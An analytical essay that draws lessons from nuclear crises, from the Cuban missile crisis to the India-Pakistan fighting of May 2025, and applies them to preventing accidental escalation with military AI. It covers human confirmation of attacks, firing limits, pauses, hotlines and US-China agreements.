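Late that morning, a Soviet unit in Cuba had shot down another U-2, killing Major Rudolf Anderson. General Leonid Garbuz later recalled that he and another general feared Anderson had photographed their missile positions. They could not find their commander or reach Moscow in time, so they decided to "take responsibility", according to the National Security Archive (2008). The plane had flown over nuclear cruise missiles near the American base at Guantanamo. Soviet defence minister Malinovsky's written report to Khrushchev, *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev* (1962), is dated the following day.

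The shootdown was accidental escalation for Khrushchev, since neither he nor his commander in Cuba had authorised it, but Kennedy thought Moscow had escalated deliberately. Paul Nitze, an assistant defense secretary, said, "They've fired the first shot," according to Space Daily. Kennedy still decided not to retaliate. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that Anderson's death may have helped to avert a nuclear war. That is possible if his death showed both leaders how little they controlled, but it could as easily have led to the air strikes.

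The American navy was using practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. Robert Kennedy recalled that news of the depth charges brought "the time of greatest worry to the President", in a passage quoted in Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). Neither he nor the President knew that each of the four Soviet submarines carried a nuclear torpedo.

One of these submarines, B-59, surfaced that night with exhausted batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board and recalled aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, and bursts of cannon fire past and alongside the boat. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade and was not there, said in 2012 that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. By Ketov's account, Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his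 equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. The National Security Archive accepts Ketov's account in outline.

Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio intercept unit, remembered the order of events differently. In his account, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted that they would "blast them now", then consulted Arkhipov and a political officer and decided to surface. Arkhipov never publicly mentioned the nuclear torpedo or his own part. The witnesses' accounts support the claim that a frightened captain came close to using a nuclear weapon and a calmer officer helped to stop him, but not the stronger, popular claim that one man's vote saved the world.

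### Cuba: the secret trade

That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to the Wilson Center, Kennedy offered a deal: if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba and would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in "four or five months". Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next day.

The public heard only about the pledge because President Kennedy wanted to protect his own reputation and American leadership of NATO, to which Turkey belonged. When Dobrynin brought a letter about the agreement, Robert Kennedy asked him to take it back because its publication could do "irreparable harm to my political career", as The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts from Dobrynin's report.

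Kennedy gave Khrushchev a way out by publicly pledging not to invade Cuba and privately promising to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev could tell people at home that the pledge had saved Cuba. It is hard to know whether the pledge alone would have been enough. Fear of American strength surely influenced Khrushchev too, and an article carried by The Cipher Brief says the Soviet Union "bowed to overwhelming US strategic power", but that strength does not explain why Kennedy thought a concession was worth making.

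The secrecy also distorted what later leaders could learn, because for 26 years officials studying the best-known success in crisis management were missing one of its main terms. According to the National Security Archive, no American official with authority to speak on the matter admitted until January 1989 that the Jupiters had been part of a deal. George, writing in 1967, could list only the non-invasion pledge as the "carrot".

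### The objection from luck

If the Soviet submarine captain Valentin Savitsky had got down the stairs and fired his nuclear torpedo in 1962, historians might now judge Kennedy's blockade a catastrophic mistake. Scott Sagan made the fullest version of this argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He asked whether organisations that handle nuclear weapons can prevent serious accidents through discipline, training and backup systems. He concluded that the evidence better fits the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in unforeseen ways and have little slack between them. Backups can add to the problem by creating new ways for the system to fail.

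In one of Sagan's cases from the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off sabotage alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly, and the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off sounded instead. Officers stopped the planes before they left the ground.

Sagan also argued that organisations learn poorly from such events because they protect their reputations. The aftermath of the missile crisis supports his argument. The official history of Maultsby's unit called his flight "100 per cent successful", and the Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years.

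Dobbs reached a similar view from later documents. He describes the crisis as "government by exhaustion", an example of the limits of crisis management. In The Moscow Times' *US Displays Secret Records From Cuban Missile Crisis*, he points out that Kennedy did not know there were 42,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. Kennedy therefore could not have calibrated his response to them, although Arthur Schlesinger had praised his handling of the crisis as "matchlessly calibrated".

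The objection applies most strongly to George's advice to pause, because a longer crisis gives accidents more time to happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day of high alert has a 2% chance of producing an accident that starts a war. A six-day blockade then carries a risk of about 11%, and a 12-day blockade about 22%. If an air strike would settle the matter in a day but had a 20% chance of starting a war, it would be riskier than the shorter blockade and slightly less risky than the longer one. Pauses are most useful when leaders also use them to stop risky activity. McNamara did this after Maultsby's flight, when he cancelled the other air-sampling missions, but by then the danger had passed.

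Luck and skill can both have mattered. Kennedy's decision not to respond immediately to the shootdown over Cuba kept an unauthorised act from causing a deliberate one, but nothing he did explains why Savitsky was slow to get below.

### Why surviving crises mislead

Every nuclear crisis that historians can study ended without a nuclear war. Suppose 100 crises with cautious leaders would produce five nuclear wars, and 100 with reckless leaders would produce 30. People who could study only the crises that ended peacefully would find 95 cautious successes and 70 reckless ones, so recklessness would seem to have worked every time. Leaders who survived also write memoirs, which can make narrow escapes look like good judgement.

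Adding crises that led to conventional war, such as July 1914 and Korea, helps because the sample then includes failures. But leaders without a nuclear-armed opponent had different reasons for caution. The sample can also exaggerate the danger, because writers pick out the most frightening incidents, and these are easier to remember than the many times when a sentry or a radar operator noticed a mistake and nothing followed. Near misses show that a danger existed, but counting them does not give its probability.

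### India's stray missile, 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile, very probably a supersonic BrahMos cruise missile, into Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight. Pakistan's air force detected the missile over India at 18:43:43. At first it seemed to be heading for an Indian firing range, and it turned towards Pakistan only after flying another 70 to 80 kilometres. It crossed the border three minutes after detection and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29. Officers had less than seven minutes from detection to impact. Indian officials said the missile had come from much farther away, near Ambala. If so, Pakistan's radars missed roughly the first three minutes of the flight.

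The missile was unarmed, damaged some civilian property and hurt nobody. Pakistan neither tried to shoot it down nor fired back. A spokesman said Pakistan was not attributing any intention to India and would let New Delhi explain, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*.

India was slow to do so. Deccan Herald's *A Broken Arrow Raises Serious Questions* reports that Pakistani officials said India had not used the military hotline between the two countries, and that India neither disputed nor explained this. India's first public statement came two days later. Meanwhile, Pakistan grounded military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March.

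The cause is still in dispute. India first blamed a "technical malfunction" (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*), and officials later blamed human error. The Federation of American Scientists thinks human error is plausible, but points out that India had a reason to play down a fault in the missile because it had just sold the BrahMos to the Philippines for about $375 million. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani institute, argues from Indian court filings that the launch was careless or deliberate and could not have been an accident. Carelessness fits India's later account, but nobody has given a convincing reason for deliberately firing one unarmed missile with no apparent target.

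Pakistan's restraint mattered, but it was relatively easy because the two countries were not in a crisis and the missile had landed before anyone had to decide on a response. Pakistani officials said that different measures apply in wartime. A hotline call could hardly have changed what the radar crews did in those seven minutes, but it could have saved Pakistan from keeping its strike aircraft on alert for several days.

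### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Three years later, India and Pakistan fought for four days. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a false-flag operation. India waited 15 days and then, early on 7 May, struck nine sites that it linked to terrorists.

The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) gives a detailed early account of the India-Pakistan crisis. India avoided Pakistani military targets on the first night and called its strikes "non-escalatory". This restraint may have contributed to Indian aircraft losses, because Pakistan's air defences were more dangerous when left alone. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six aircraft, and the Stimson Center found evidence for up to four. Trying to signal limited aims seems to have directly hurt India's chances of winning.

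The signals then became confused. India said Pakistan had attacked it with drones on the night of 7 May. The next morning, India struck back at air defence radars and called this proportionate. But Pakistan denied sending any drones, so its public saw the Indian strikes as new aggression. Even Pakistanis who believed India could think that hitting Lahore and Karachi, the country's largest cities, was out of proportion to drones over smaller Indian cities.

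The fighting peaked and ended within a day. The times below are Indian, and those for the hotline calls come from Indian officials.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, 9:30 p.m. | US Vice President Vance warns Prime Minister Modi of a high probability of dramatic escalation |
| 10 May, after 1:40 a.m. | India reports missile attacks on its air bases |
| About 3 a.m. | India hits Nur Khan airbase, near Pakistan's capital, one of at least 11 sites it strikes that night |
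| 8 a.m. | Reuters reports that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons |
| By 8:30 a.m. | US Secretary of State Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief |
| 9:15 a.m. | Pakistan's director of military operations calls the hotline, and his Indian counterpart does not answer |
| 11 a.m. | Pakistan's defence minister says no nuclear meeting is scheduled |
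| 1:15 p.m. | The two directors speak briefly |
| 3:30 p.m. | They agree to a ceasefire |
| 5:25 p.m. | President Trump announces it |

India and Pakistan each say they were responding to the other. Pakistan's foreign minister told Reuters that India's attack on the Nur Khan air base "left us with no option but to retaliate". India says Pakistani missiles began arriving more than an hour before that attack. Nur Khan is just over a mile from the headquarters that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning, so Pakistani officers might have mistaken the strike for an attack on their nuclear command, though nobody has shown that they did.

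The reason the fighting stopped is also disputed. Trump said the United States had mediated the ceasefire and that he had offered trade as an inducement. India says the two militaries agreed to it directly and denies that trade played a part. The timing is consistent with both accounts. Rubio seems to have obtained Pakistan's agreement and passed it to India, while India insisted on concluding the deal through the hotline. The Stimson Center thinks American diplomacy, the damage from India's strikes and Pakistan's sense that it had hit back all contributed.

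Missiles crossed the border in minutes, but leaders made their main choices about once a day. Most of the long-range attacks came at night, which left daylight hours for assessing damage and making calls. India also let about four hours pass between the first hotline call and the first conversation between the directors. Officials said the Indian director was in meetings, but the government may equally have been deciding what to say or letting Pakistan wait.

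For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from the two countries. She concludes that both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, and that this confidence led them to take greater risks with conventional weapons. Her interviewees did not make the decisions, and they spoke after the crisis had ended safely. But if leaders also think they can control escalation, having survived past crises does not justify that belief, and the next exchange may start at the level of escalation where this one stopped.

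### Which lessons recur

According to Levy, in *Deterrence & Coercive Diplomacy*, George wanted generalisations that state the conditions under which they hold. He did not expect to find rules that fit every crisis.

The best-supported lesson is that leaders should expect acts that nobody at the top ordered, and should find out who ordered a hostile act before responding. The U-2 incidents, B-59 and the stray BrahMos all support this, and in each case someone held back. But leaders can check first only when waiting is not too dangerous. Kennedy could absorb the loss of one aircraft, and the BrahMos had already landed in Pakistan. A leader who believes that hundreds of warheads are on the way may not be able to wait.

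The Cuban and May 2025 crises also ended in ways that each government could defend at home. Kennedy kept a concession secret, while India and Pakistan both claimed victory, which was easier because so many facts about the fighting were unclear. But Pervaiz (2026) argues in *One Year After Pahalgam* that the two countries' conflicting accounts could affect their next crisis. If both governments think that force worked, both have a reason to use it sooner.

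The South Asian cases also show that a direct line is not enough. India apparently did not use its line to Pakistan in 2022 and did not answer it for hours in 2025. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such line in 1962, but two men meeting in Washington still reached a deal in one evening because both governments wanted one.

The evidence for deliberating at length in secret comes mostly from the Cuban missile crisis. In 2025, India took more than twice as long as Kennedy had before acting and still began with air strikes, so extra days help only if leaders use them to look for alternatives. Kennedy's secret missile trade is also a single case, and a government today might find it harder to keep such a bargain secret.

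Outside mediation has helped in several crises between India and Pakistan, including those of 1990, 1999 and 2001–02. It depended on a power that both sides would listen to, usually the United States. In a crisis between the United States and China, no third country would have comparable influence over both.

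## Pauses, communication and agreements for military AI

The United States and China would have no outside power to mediate in a crisis, so they would have to rely on their own restraint and on arrangements made beforehand. Each country can adopt some safeguards alone, but others, such as a hotline, require both to take part.

### Time to decide and a person to confirm

A government whose forces can survive a first strike has less reason to fear that waiting means losing its weapons, so it can take time to check an alarm, as the launch-on-warning example showed. Horowitz describes a related fear, that AI could speed up conventional war so much that a country loses before its leaders can make a reasoned nuclear decision. Leaders who fear this might authorize field officers in advance to launch nuclear weapons. Protected command posts and communications would reduce that temptation, but they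 are expensive and take years to build. A rival may also think that a better-protected government will take bigger risks.

Requiring a person to confirm an action guards against software acting on a mistake that the person might have caught. A government would list the acts that need approval, such as firing on a crewed ship, striking another country's territory or attacking a satellite. The list has to account for how long approval takes. Suppose a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour appears 25 kilometres from a Blue ship. The crew has 100 seconds, so a 40-second check leaves a minute to shoot. At three times that speed, the crew has 33 seconds and can't finish the check. Blue could therefore let its guns fire at missiles without approval, but require approval before they fire at anything that might have people aboard.

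That rule still depends on the software distinguishing a missile from an aircraft, which Patriot failed to do with the British Tornado. Approval is also worth little unless the person giving it has other information, such as a second sensor reading, and time to look at it. Commanders can object that an enemy without such a check may shoot first.

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. "Informing" is a broad word that could cover the officer who reads the radar, and perhaps an analyst whose chatbot drafts a report that reaches the president.

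### Limits on where and when weapons may fire

Blue can't test its autonomous weapons against Red's before a crisis, but it can limit the circumstances in which they meet. It might allow an armed drone boat to fire only within 20 kilometres of Blue's coast, at most four times, and only in the six hours after an officer enables firing. Once the boat leaves the area or the time runs out, it holds its fire until somebody renews the permission. The Jarrett's automatic gun probably wouldn't have hit the battleship Missouri in 1991 if the crew had set a similar limit to block it from firing towards friendly ships.

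An enemy who learns the limits can wait at 21 kilometres, or until the seventh hour. Blue will therefore want to keep the limits secret, but secret limits don't reassure Red. As a compromise, Blue could announce only what its weapons will never fire at, such as aircraft in airline corridors. Red could still abuse this by sending an attack down a corridor, as Admiral Crowe thought an attacker might do in the Gulf.

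### A pause that only one side observes

An automatic pause, such as a firebreak after the first salvo, is meant for when these limits have failed and two systems are already shooting at each other. The five-second trading pause in the Flash Crash applied to everyone at once, but Blue can pause only its own forces. A military pause would probably also have to last several minutes, so that a person could learn what happened and reach someone with authority to end the fighting.

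Whether Blue should risk a pause depends on how likely Red is to stop too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Blue's leaders count a mutual pause as no loss, a continued exchange as a loss of 50, and pausing while Red keeps firing as a loss of 60. Firing on a Red that has paused costs them 10, because it turns an accident into a war they did not want. If q is the probability that Red pauses, the expected losses are:

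pausing: 60(1 − q)

firing: 10q + 50(1 − q)

Pausing is better when q is above 50%. Blue can lower that threshold by changing how the pause is designed. If its batteries stop attacking Red but keep shooting down incoming missiles, Blue's loss from a one-sided pause might be 52 instead of 60. Blue should then pause if it thinks there is more than a 17% chance that Red will do the same. In practice, some missiles can both attack and defend, so Red might mistake a defensive shot for an attack that breaks the pause.

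Telling Red about the pause in advance would help Red stop if it wants to, but it would also tell a hostile Red exactly when Blue will hold its fire. If Blue's leaders would gain by firing on Red after it had paused, pausing isn't worthwhile for them however likely Red is to pause. Red may suspect them of seeing such a gain even if they don't.

### Practice with wrong advice

The officer who confirms a shot or reviews a pause may accept whatever the software recommends. One remedy is to let officers see the software fail in training. Horowitz cites two experiments, both using simulated control systems and software that diagnosed faults. In one, *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found that people who had met a few of the software's failures in training later checked its advice more thoroughly. Only 24 people took part, and the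 training reduced their tendency to accept the advice unchecked but did not eliminate it.

The kind of failure people experience in training seems to matter. In *Experience of Automation Failures in Training* (2016), Juergen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell trained some people with software that occasionally missed a fault. When the software later gave a wrong diagnosis, they were still very likely to follow it. A crew that has practised only with systems that miss contacts may be just as unready for an airliner labelled "F-14".

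Training with staged software failures takes up exercise time, and commanders may not want crews to distrust equipment they will need. If the software is wrong once in a thousand cases in real use but once in five during training, crews might also learn to reject good advice. Instructors could stage frequent failures but tell crews the real rate.

### The 1963 hotline

The American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. The line was a teleprinter link, although films show it as a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language. Putting messages in writing left a record and reduced the danger of a hasty remark or an interpreter's mistake.

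During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty. An American carrier launched aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. A hotline suits this sort of message well because the message explained a movement that Soviet ships could see. No one can know how Moscow would have reacted without it.

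Governments have more reason to leave a crisis hotline unanswered than to refuse to set one up, since a hotline costs little. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Staying silent can also be a way of bargaining, as it may have been for India in 2025. American officials say China also worries that better crisis communication would make American forces bolder near its coast.

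### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s shadowing and crowding each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals, and avoid simulating attacks on its ships or aiming weapons at them. The two navies also had to give notice of dangerous exercises and meet every year to review incidents.

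The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones judged in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents had become rarer. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of this, but the yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended many other contacts. Some dangerous conduct continued. In 1984 the Soviet carrier Minsk fired flares at an American frigate, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

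The agreement probably lasted because it restricted the two navies so little. Neither gave up a ship or a mission, and the Americans resisted Soviet proposals for fixed minimum distances. Each captain could also see whether the other was pointing a gun at him.

### An agreement for autonomous systems

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model, to reduce the risk that an accident with an AI-enabled system escalates. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about the military machine-learning systems they deploy. The United States and China could build it on their existing maritime talks. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how both sides had carried out their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement*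 (2026).

Rules like those of 1972 might require an uncrewed boat to broadcast that nobody is aboard, keep its distance from crewed ships and turn away on an agreed signal. A captain could check all of that from the bridge, but not whether the boat obeyed a rule against automatic firing near another country's ships, because it looks the same whether automatic firing is on or off. Sharing information about how the boats behave would also help an opponent trick them. Governments might therefore accept rules about how the boats move long before they accept rules about the boats' software.

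### Reporting an attack that nobody ordered

Suppose one of Blue's drone boats sinks a Red patrol boat, and nobody in Blue's government ordered the attack. Blue should send its first message within minutes, over a line that Red has agreed to staff. Blue should include only what it knows: where and when the boat fired, that no one ordered the attack, and what Blue has switched off in response. Guessing at the cause is risky, because Blue might have to change its explanation later, as India did after its stray missile.

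An apology alone should do little to reassure Red. Suppose Red thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely, and expects an apology after 95% of accidents and 80% of deliberate attacks. After an apology, Red should still put the chance of a deliberate attack at 46%.

Red can learn more from Blue's actions. If Blue would recall every boat of that type after 90% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, seeing the recall would cut the chance that the incident was deliberate from 50% to 10%. The assumption about deliberate attacks is weak, because a government that wanted to sink one boat to test Red's reaction would lose little by recalling its own boats afterwards.

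Blue could also hand over the boat's recordings. To show that nobody has altered them, it could routinely send Red a hash of each recording soon after making it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone edits the file but does not reveal its contents. Red could later check the recording against the hash it already held. This would not prove that the recording was complete, or that nobody had given the boat a hidden instruction. Blue's navy would also resist the handover, because the recordings would show how its sensors work.

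If Red accepted every claim that software was to blame, Blue could use that excuse for deliberate attacks. An agreement could make the excuse less useful by requiring compensation whether or not a government intended the attack. As a partial precedent, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting liability. That settlement took more than seven years, but Red's leaders might have to decide within hours whether to shoot back.

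### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Nearly all recent commitments on military AI, including the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, are declarations or political understandings, which create no legal duty. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, call the statement a valuable first step. It does not cover the warnings and intelligence on which a president would base a decision to use nuclear weapons.

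The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz. They commit, among other things, to train the people who use military AI systems and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither China nor Russia was among the first countries to endorse it.

American and Chinese leaders went further in 2026, at least on paper. In May they agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House version uses President Trump's term for AI,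 "super intelligence". Trump was nonetheless reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's AI models. It is unclear whether Blue's drone boat would count as such an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

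A separate military agreement may be more useful in a crisis. The Chinese and American armed forces agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Their officials discussed faster ways to communicate at a meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). They were still negotiating the memorandum in mid-November. Disagreements within the American administration had slowed the talks, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Церковный in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026).

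Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes no Chinese official on the agreement. In one version Bessent gave, people should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, and in another, before any "major military operation". A missile battery that fires by itself at one aircraft would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

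The word "involved" is just as vague, since it might mean approving each shot or switching on the battery that morning. People were involved throughout the operation against the Chinese cargo ship, so neither version would have prevented it. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

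At a United Nations arms conference in Geneva on 21 November, governments agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

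Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising among other things to share alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alert system would therefore not connect the two governments most likely to need it.

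| Commitment | Legal force | What another government could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Binding | How ships behave near each other |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | None | Published policies, but not whether crews follow them |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | None | Very little |
| US–China AI incident channel, September 2026 | Political agreement | Whether the other side sends alerts and answers them |
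| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | None that either side has published | Very little |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | Whether signatories pass on alerts about incidents that become known |
| Geneva rules on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Nothing until there is a text |

### What inspectors could verify

Making a rule binding does not make it easier to check. Nuclear treaties worked partly because inspectors could measure physical things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from the outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Even a treaty that can be checked may not last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

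The same paper argues that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement. Researchers can examine a model's internals, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Private companies develop much of the technology, which may change while diplomats are still negotiating. The paper argues that confidence-building measures are more promising for now. These reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits.

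A country could still observe whether its rival follows some military rules. Red could count Blue's drone boats, track whether they stay out of an agreed area, and test whether Blue answers the hotline at night. Blue could also invite Red's officers to watch a boat wait for a person's approval before it fires, but an engineer could remove that step with a software update after the visit.
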